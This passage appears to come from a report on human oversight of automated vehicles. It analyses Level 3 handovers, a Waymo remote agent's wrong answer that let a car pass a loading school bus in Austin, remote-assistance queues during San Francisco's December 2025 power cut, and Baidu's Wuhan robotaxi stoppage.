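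In this study, drivers who started to brake or steer late relative to how quickly the car was closing on the hazard were more likely to crash, but a long takeover time did not predict a crash. In the runs that ended in a collision, drivers began to act only when they were about 3.3 seconds or less from impact at their current closing speed. The researchers concluded that designers should focus more on getting drivers to start avoiding hazards early than on how soon they take the controls.

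Regulation 157 allows the system to hand over control once it detects the driver's hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Both are necessary for safe driving, but neither shows that the driver has understood the situation. Researchers also have no standard way to measure the quality of a takeover, which makes it difficult to write a better test into law.

### What the driver decides

The driver decides little during a transition demand. The manufacturer has declared in advance which types of situation trigger a demand, and the system determines when to issue it. The driver then gets the whole driving task back, often because conditions have become too difficult for the software, whereas the remote worker in the van example answered a single question while the ADS kept driving.

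Some decisions before and after a request to take over are clearly the driver's. She decides whether to switch the system on and whether to read a book while it drives. In normal operation, she can override it at any time. If the car has stopped by itself, she decides whether and when it sets off again. Remote staff make the same kind of key decision for driverless taxis.

A manufacturer can reply that the car's safety does not depend on the driver taking over, and that doing so mainly saves the driver from being stranded on the motorway. Under Regulation 157, if the driver fails to take over during the demand, the system must stop the car while minimising the risk to the people in it and to other road users. This is more than SAE International's definition of Level 3 requires.

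The reply holds for a sleeping or distracted driver, with two reservations. Stopping in a live motorway lane is still dangerous, and an alert driver could often have avoided stopping there. The regulation also recognises that the system may be unable to meet its requirements after a severe failure, in which case the system need only aim to enable a safe handover.

The ADS's duty to cope with a driver who does not respond gives limited protection when a driver takes over before she understands what is happening. If she takes the wheel after two seconds and looks ahead, the system may switch off, and she loses the remaining eight seconds of automated driving. Automatic emergency braking and similar safety systems must stay on, but the ADS no longer steers the car or plans its path.

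A drafting proposal for the UN's newer rules on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would have the system reduce its control gradually during a handover and allow it to retake full control if the person was not driving safely. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the UN adopted the new rules in June 2026 and that they take effect in January 2027. If the final text contains such a provision, the system can reverse a handover. That would protect a confused driver, but it would also require software to judge in real time whether a human is driving well enough.

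### The Level 3 cars that manufacturers withdrew

By late 2026 the two best-known Level 3 systems in Europe and the United States were being phased out. Mercedes-Benz had introduced Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. As recently as June 2025, its American subsidiary announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including some construction zones (MBUSA, 2025). In January 2026, electrive reported that the company was pausing the system (*Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance*, 2026). Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, noted that this left American buyers of private cars with no Level 3 system.

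Mercedes halted the programme because low speeds, restrictive conditions and geographic limits had held down demand, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). The company had raised the top speed to 95 km/h in Germany, but S&P Global (2026) expected it to drop Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS there too.

BMW is discontinuing its equivalent, Personal Pilot, with the 2026 revision of the 7 Series. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand.

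These reasons are mainly commercial, but they are connected to the problem of handing over control. S&P Global describes a Level 3 option that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and disappointed customers because it was of limited use and regularly deactivated. They were paying for time away from driving, and each transition demand reduced that time. A system that works in fewer conditions issues these demands more often.

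Industry respondents to a McKinsey survey cited by TimesLIVE estimated that developing a motorway Level 3 system costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Some executives and outside experts also argue that passing control back and forth is unworkable or dangerous and leaves liability unclear.

Mercedes has for now gone back to supervised driving, which returns the driver to the monitoring role that Level 3 was meant to end. Its MB.Drive Assist Pro follows a route through city streets while the driver watches. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that early access begins in selected Californian cities in December 2026. But company representatives told WardsAuto that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (about 130 km/h).

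Other manufacturers are still planning their first systems:

| Manufacturer | Plan | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Level 3 cars in China, where it has a permit to test in Hefei | Deliveries in 2027 |
| Ford | Hands-off, eyes-off driving on certain highways, for an extra fee | 2028 |
| General Motors | Eyes-off driving, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ | 2028 |

*Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Volkswagen plan, and *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (TimesLIVE, 2026) gives the dates for Ford and General Motors. Honda has also announced plans for a Level 3 system. General Motors intends to extend its system from the Escalade to large petrol SUVs and pickups, then to crossovers, but it has given no date for that (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to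 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

The withdrawals by Mercedes and BMW do not show what buyers in China or Japan could order in late 2026. A permit to test a Level 3 car on public roads, like Volkswagen's, does not allow its holder to sell one to the public.

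## A remote worker's wrong answer about a school bus, Austin 2026

On 12 January 2026, a remote worker gave a wrong answer to a question from a driverless Waymo car, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The main public account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

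### The question and the answer

At about 7:55 that morning, in daylight and clear weather, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped.

The Waymo, an empty Jaguar I-Pace, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The ADS sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

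The automated vehicle and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus. Until the remote worker answered, the ADS had behaved better than any of the five drivers.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No", so any explanation is a guess for now. The agent may have overlooked the signals on a screen, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. The agent may also have assumed the signals were inactive because four vehicles had already gone past.

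*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, also raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither explanation fits the known facts well. The agent worked in Michigan, while the Waymo agents who hold only foreign licences work abroad. The car stood facing the bus long enough for four vehicles to pass, so an image a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

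The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported then that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, allows up to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026, and no final report seems to have appeared by early November.

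### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Much of the public detail comes from letters to Markey, a Massachusetts senator who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and also contains Waymo's letter of 17 February. Waymo had described the agents' tools earlier, in *Fleet response* (2024). Put together, the two documents give this sequence:

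1. The ADS encounters an ambiguous scene and sends a request. No agent has been watching the car. Waymo designed the ADS to ask in some cases even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. The request goes to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the ADS has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
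4. The agent replies. Depending on the request, the reply may answer a question (such as which lane a row of cones closes), tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.
5. The ADS checks the reply against current conditions, then uses it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

According to Waymo, the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers. Conditions can change after an agent answers, and in one video that Waymo cites, the ADS waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. If the connection fails, the car should find a place to pull over. If remote help is not enough, Waymo can send somebody to drive the car away.

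Some tasks, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty, are much simpler than judging traffic. The most difficult tasks go to an Event Response Team, which works only in the United States and deals with collisions, police and tow trucks.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents, including the Event Response Team, were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent spent on duty, so there cannot be an agent watching each trip. These figures do not show how busy the agents are, because Waymo does not publish the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests can overwhelm a small pool of agents, as happened during the San Francisco power cut of December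 2025.

About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence and English at level B2, an upper-intermediate standard. Waymo trains them in local road rules. Applicants in all locations must have at least five years of clean driving records, and they take drug, colour vision and spatial recognition tests. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and they recertify every six months.

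When an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires remedial training. This is a sensible response to carelessness, but it would not help much if the agent had answered a badly designed question using a poor image, because the next agent would face the same question and a similar image.

Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time. The two can conflict, since an agent who rewinds the video to see whether a stop arm is out takes longer to answer. Waymo has not said how it weighs them, so there is no evidence that time pressure contributed to the wrong answer in Austin.

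In 2025 the testing organisation TÜV SÜD audited the programme, visited one of its sites and confirmed that the programme followed the AVSC's recommendations on remote assistance. The audit covered training, daily practice and whether agents were assisting the cars or driving them. An organisation can pass such an audit and still get individual answers wrong. Waymo's summary of the audit doesn't include an error rate.

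### The delay

Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If an agent's reply takes as long to get back as the video signal takes to arrive, a round trip takes about 300 milliseconds for the American centres and 500 for those abroad.

At 35 mph a car covers 15.6 metres per second. It travels about 8 m, or nearly two car lengths, in 500 milliseconds and just under 5 m in 300 milliseconds, before the agent has spent any time looking or thinking. Both delays are medians, so half of all transmissions take longer.

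The time the agent takes to reply matters more. Waymo describes the average interval between request and reply as "a matter of seconds". If that meant four seconds, a car travelling at a steady 35 mph would cover about 63 m. No remote agent, wherever they were, could reliably stop it from hitting a child who ran into the road. Waymo likewise says it does not design these requests for avoiding collisions, which is the job of the ADS.

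Markey's office criticises the companies for widely varying latencies and warns that every millisecond could count in a dangerous situation. This argument is strong for remote driving, where a person has to react to what the car is doing, but weaker for a question like the one in Austin, where the car was stopped and could have waited a minute for a correct answer.

### "Advice, not control"

Waymo describes its agents' role as "advice, not control". The phrase is accurate about who moves the car. The agent in Novi did not steer, accelerate or choose a path, and the ADS could reject the agent's reply.

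But the agent's answer evidently determined whether the car went. The car had stopped, the ADS sent the agent a query about whether the signals were active, the agent answered "No", and the car drove on. The preliminary account does not rule out that the car would have moved anyway, since Waymo cars had passed other school buses without any reported advice. Still, the order of events makes the answer the most likely reason the car moved when it did.

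In the four-stage model by Parasuraman and colleagues, the agent took part only in the second stage:

| Stage | What happened in Austin | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras and other sensors recorded the bus | ADS |
| Analysing it | "No" to the question about active signals | Remote agent |
| Selecting an action | Resume the trip | ADS, using logic that engineers had built in |
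| Carrying it out | Drive past the bus | ADS |

Very little was left to decide at the third stage. Drivers may pass a stationary bus that has no active signals, so after the agent's answer the ADS had no further reason to wait. The agent had answered a factual question, and the engineers had determined in advance what would follow from the answer. Neither decided that a car should pass a bus that was loading children. This makes it harder to say who made the key decision, and it would be unfair to hold the person who typed "No" solely responsible.

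The ADS's ability to reject advice was supposed to prevent this kind of outcome. Every company that Markey questioned gave a similar assurance. Zoox, which runs robotaxis, wrote that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances, and it does, because the car acted on the remote worker's incorrect "No".

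The assurance still holds in a narrower form, because an ADS can check a proposed path for people and objects and reject it if the vehicle would hit them. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this check failed in Austin. A factual answer is harder to check, because the ADS often requests one when its own analysis is uncertain. The ADS may therefore be least able to catch an agent's mistake in the cases where it most needs the agent's help.

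A car also has to do more than avoid objects near a school bus. The law makes everyone stop because a child may run out from behind the bus, too close for any driver or computer to brake in time. A car that passes an active bus takes away that protection, even if its sensors work perfectly.

### Safer ways to ask about a bus

The prompt asked two questions at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was a city bus, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. Separate questions would have let the ADS tell which the agent meant. If the agent had confirmed a school bus but denied that any stop arm was out, the software could have checked that claim against the camera images.

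The two errors also differ greatly in severity. A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait for no reason, while a wrong "No" sends it past children. With an asymmetric default, "Yes" would hold the car at once, but "No" would need further support before the car moved.

How much support a "No" answer provides depends partly on how often the bus's signals are active when the ADS sends agents the question. Suppose that it sends the question 1,000 times, that the signals are active in 900 of those cases, and that agents are right 98% of the time. They would answer "No" correctly in 98 of the 100 inactive cases and wrongly in 18 of the 900 active ones, so about 16% of the "No" answers would be wrong. If the signals were active in only 100 of the 1,000 cases, about 0.2% of the "No" answers would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but Waymo could calculate the real ones from its logs.

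A second opinion would reduce the error further. In the example with 900 active cases, if two agents made mistakes independently, both would say "No" wrongly less than once and correctly 96 times, so about 0.4% of double "No" answers would be wrong. Real agents would not be fully independent. If glare hid the lights or passing traffic made the bus look inactive, both might make the same mistake. Showing the second agent a different camera view and hiding the first agent's answer would help. A second opinion would also mean more work for a small pool of agents and a longer wait for the car.

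Engineers could also make the ADS reject an answer that contradicts its sensors. If it had detected flashing lights or an extended arm with high confidence, it would respond to a "No" by keeping the car stopped and sending the question to a supervisor. This would not help if the sensors had also missed the signals. It could also strand a car when a bus's stop arm was broken or the software had mistaken another vehicle for a school bus, and a person's judgement is useful in both cases.

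Waiting may be the best safeguard. Someone who considers passing a loading bus a thousand times worse than a needless wait should let the car go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. In the example, even two independent "No" answers do not bring the chance that low. But a bus usually finishes loading fairly soon, and once it retracts its arms and drives off, nobody has to judge whether its signals are active. The ADS could wait that long unless it was blocking an emergency vehicle.

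### What seven companies told the Senate

Markey's questions went to Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies' letters and their later correspondence with his office allow a partial comparison:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
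| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes | Michigan | 100–140, worst case 500 |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, and drive remotely as a last resort | Texas and California | Not given |
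| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest lanes or paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | Worst case 333 |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies to describe direct remote control as part of its service. Its staff may take over only after they have tried everything else, and the vehicle must be standing still when they begin. They may then drive it at up to 2 mph, or up to 10 mph if the ADS grants them access. Tesla's reason is that a remote worker can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

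Under the SAE definitions this is remote driving, so delay matters more than it does when a remote worker only gives advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car moves about 1.3 m in that time, which is manageable on an empty shoulder but could be too far beside a pedestrian. Tesla did not disclose its latency but told Markey that its system checks the connection before accepting commands.

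Waymo has built a tool that lets a member of its Event Response Team prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Waymo maintains that none of its staff can drive a car remotely, but a worker who chooses when the car moves and at which angle is doing something very like driving, even at 2 mph.

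Only Waymo used staff abroad, and only Waymo had a substantial share of agents without US licences. Motional made exceptions for a few workers whose disabilities prevented them from getting a licence. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No US federal standard sets qualifications or hours for this work, whereas German law defines the remote supervisor's duties.

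All seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not material, because the ADS resolves most of them without an answer. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo kept that confidential.

According to Motional, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 about 6% did, because the software had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Decisions about obstacles had moved from remote staff to engineers. These figures are shares of all interactions, so Motional's vehicles may not have needed less help overall.

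Markey also asked about every crash, disengagement or near-miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported no such crashes or near-misses. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Waymo sent its letter five weeks after the incident in Austin, and the NTSB published the agent's wrong answer two weeks after that. It is debatable whether passing a bus without a crash counts as a near-miss, but without the NTSB the public might not have learned that an agent was involved.

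The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 31 March that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate how companies use remote staff. He was also preparing legislation on latency, reporting, and the workers' locations and qualifications.

### The recall and the recall query

NHTSA was investigating how Waymo cars behave around school buses before the incident in Austin. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel had stopped beside a school bus, then driven around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

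Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes registered itself as blocking the bus and set off again to clear the path.

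Waymo installed a fix in all the vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The company did not mention remote agents in its explanation, and the fault it described could send a car past a bus without any answer from a person.

The incident on 12 January came eight weeks after the correction, and the recall explanation does not describe it. The car cautiously waited and sent a question to a remote worker, whose wrong answer cleared it to proceed. Better software for recognising school buses could have made the question unnecessary, but changing how the car reacts to being in a bus's way would not have corrected the worker's answer.

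Violations continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented by late November. The district also asked Waymo that month to suspend service during school bus hours. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had recorded 23 violations by late January, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

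In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed.

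Neither side's statement gives a rate. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and the query came almost a year after it. More violations could therefore have happened after the correction even if each car committed them less often. The total that NHTSA counted is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The absence of citations since March is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to record the car. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras.

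Comparisons with human drivers are also uncertain. Waymo told CBS News that it was confident its cars do better than people around school buses, and that they encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Koopman roughly estimates that they may commit about ten times as many school-bus violations as human drivers. A proper comparison would need the number of encounters for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, recorded in the same way.

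Even less is known about how much agents contribute to the problem. Most of the violations have no published link to remote staff, and the NTSB's preliminary account describes an agent's answer in only one. To estimate how often agents get this question wrong, researchers would need to know how many times Waymo's cars had sent it to agents and how many of the answers were false. The public information is consistent with one wrong answer in 200 or one in 200,000.

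## Too many requests for human confirmation: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, three weeks before a remote worker gave a Waymo car a wrong answer in Austin. Traffic signals went dark, and some driverless Waymo cars stopped at intersections to wait for a person to confirm that they could cross. Waymo's remote workers could not answer quickly enough.

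### From noon to six o'clock

The best evidence comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. Waymo (2026) submitted its account on 30 January. The city's transport agency (SFMTA) replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments.

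| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car blocks on the way |
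| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |

Waymo has not explained why the requests surged five hours after the first signals failed. The sun sets just before 5 p.m. in San Francisco at that time of year, so darkness may have made the intersections harder to interpret. Traffic had also had time to build up.

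Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. They made 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually continued by itself. People had to retrieve the others. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops, about two per car.

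Waymo cautions that some of these stops resulted from congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine delays such as a crowded merge, rather than from dark signals. It also argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. These are fair objections to using 1,593 as a measure of the confirmation problem. But the total also doesn't show how serious the worst stops were, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

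Waymo's cars crossed most dark signals without a long stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, at least 5,400 of those crossings would have involved no long stop.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then goes in turn. The ADS could do this without help, but in some cases it requested confirmation from a remote agent, and the car stayed where it was until an agent responded. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked during smaller power cuts.

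According to Waymo, the ADS usually resolves a request by itself while it waits. This works when the situation changes, for example when a delivery van drives off. But a signal stays dark during a power cut, so a car that was too uncertain to cross at first probably learned little by waiting.

It is unclear what the agents were supposed to check. The ADS has to pick gaps in cross traffic itself, because someone watching delayed video cannot do so safely. An agent could confirm that a signal was dark, rather than hidden from the camera, and that no police officer was directing traffic. The answer about the signal would have been the same at one intersection after another that evening, but the answer about police could vary, since officers were directing traffic by hand at some intersections.

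### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so this calculation uses assumed numbers. Suppose 70 agents are on duty, roughly the number Waymo reported for its whole fleet in February 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds. The agents can then handle 140 requests a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, agents are busy 71% of the time and cars rarely wait long.

If requests rise to 200 a minute and 140 a minute are answered, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. Within five minutes of the start of the surge, a new request waits more than two minutes. After ten minutes, the backlog is 600 and a new request waits 600 ÷ 140, or about 4.3 minutes.

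A real backlog would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests, and it could not exceed the number of cars. If the 829 cars in the area send 200 requests a minute when all are driving, each car sends one after about 4.1 minutes of driving. At 140 answers a minute, the agents need 5.9 minutes to answer one request from every car. The delay therefore settles at the difference, about 1.8 minutes per request, with about 250 cars standing still at any time.

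The result depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If agents need a minute rather than 30 seconds, they can handle only 70 requests a minute, and the delay rises from 1.8 to 7.7 minutes. About 540 of the 829 cars would then be waiting. Agents may well take longer than usual to judge scenes in a dark, congested city. Stopped cars can also block others, which may then need help.

In this example, 100 agents working nonstop could handle 200 requests a minute if each took 30 seconds. But a company that staffs for an ordinary day relies on its cars needing help at different times, and a power cut gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts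 over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

### Dispatchers on hold

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. They received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. Those calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and SFMTA reports that the dispatchers spent a large majority of that time on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

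Staff first called about the blocked ambulance at 5:28 p.m. and called again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. A dispatcher who called at 5:43 about the car on Grant Avenue was still on hold ten minutes later.

Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. He sent his first message about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article republished as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). The city had needed his texts before, though they are a poor substitute for a working hotline. In June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo without an effective response until the mayor sent a text.

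At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests that had delayed its remote agents. The hotline delay mattered because dispatchers knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine. If agents answered requests in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance would have waited as long as one on a quiet street. Waymo has since set up a triage system for operational problems.

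Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. In seven incidents, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Mawakana texted Lurie at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations were clear and that her teams had cleared them before 7.

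The city acknowledges it often cannot separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. The previous Saturday is also a weak comparison, because the traffic signals were working then. But the city believes its records miss many incidents, because its employees put emergency duties ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents.

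### What a car should do when the answer is late

Engineers have to decide in advance what a car does if nobody answers its request. It could wait, proceed cautiously or leave the road.

Waiting keeps a car from driving into an intersection that its software has misunderstood. It would have been the right response to the school bus in Austin, but a power cut can last for hours, and a car waiting at the front of a lane holds up everyone behind it. The delay also mainly affects people outside the car, including the patient expecting the ambulance.

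William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that Waymo could have avoided the jams by letting its cars operate without the extra human check. The thousands of successful crossings support his argument. But treating an intersection as a four-way stop is dangerous if a police officer is directing traffic there or if other drivers do not stop. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars after some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a human check catches such mistakes, the cars would be less safe without it.

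A car that pulls over clears the lane without crossing the junction. However, it needs a free space at the kerb, which it may not be able to reach in gridlock. It may also leave a passenger on an unlit street far from home, and someone has to fetch the car if it cannot set off again. Waymo had cars pull over after it suspended service. Mawakana told Lurie that, given the congestion, this was sometimes better than driving back to base.

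A car could also combine the three. The ADS could send its request while approaching the intersection and stop before entering it. If no answer came within, say, 20 seconds and it detected nobody directing traffic, it could cross as at a four-way stop. If it detected someone, or was still unsure, it could look for a place to pull over while its request stayed in the queue. A time limit of zero would amount to Riggs's proposal, and having no limit would repeat what happened in December. Engineers would have to choose the limit by weighing delays to other people against a higher risk of a collision.

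### Fewer requests and earlier warnings

Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of confirmations or bring people in sooner. By the end of January 2026, it had installed an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals. In December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension, although a queue can become unmanageable within minutes. Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the ADS more context and reduces requests.

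A single mark on a region can show whether the power is out there, but not whether an officer is standing in a particular intersection. If the mark is wrong or outdated, cars might too readily treat a signal hidden behind a truck as dark.

These measures address only power cuts. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with local agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in the commission's current rulemaking. Koopman argues that, after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could disable traffic signals, roads and phone networks all at once, when emergency vehicles need clear streets.

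Waymo also says it has improved its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis, but Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) notes that the company gave no numbers.

Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026, after cars got stuck on streets flooded by a storm, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It acted earlier than in December, but still too late to keep every intersection clear. There is no public evidence that a shortage of remote staff caused these stops.

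### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

Remote support failed passengers more severely in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the city's roads, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to step out into fast traffic.

One passenger, a Mr Lu, was on an elevated road with trucks passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that his car's SOS function did not get him help and that his calls from the rear screen kept disconnecting. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder. He left at about 11 p.m., when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived.

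The cause is still uncertain. Police preliminarily called it a system failure. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars automatically stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, though police reported no injuries. Baidu had not published the cause or its corrections when it resumed service in some outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

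If the connection did fail, neither extra agents nor a blackout warning sent over the same network could have helped the cars. The cars would have needed a safe default that worked without any contact. The final draft of China's mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, addresses this case. According to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), an ADS may not rely on remote assistance to perform the dynamic driving task. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle must respond appropriately by itself, for example by making a safe stop. Much depends on how regulators interpret "safe", because a car can also stop by itself in the middle lane of an elevated road.

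## Deciding whether a car may move after a collision: San Francisco 2023 and Santa Monica 2026

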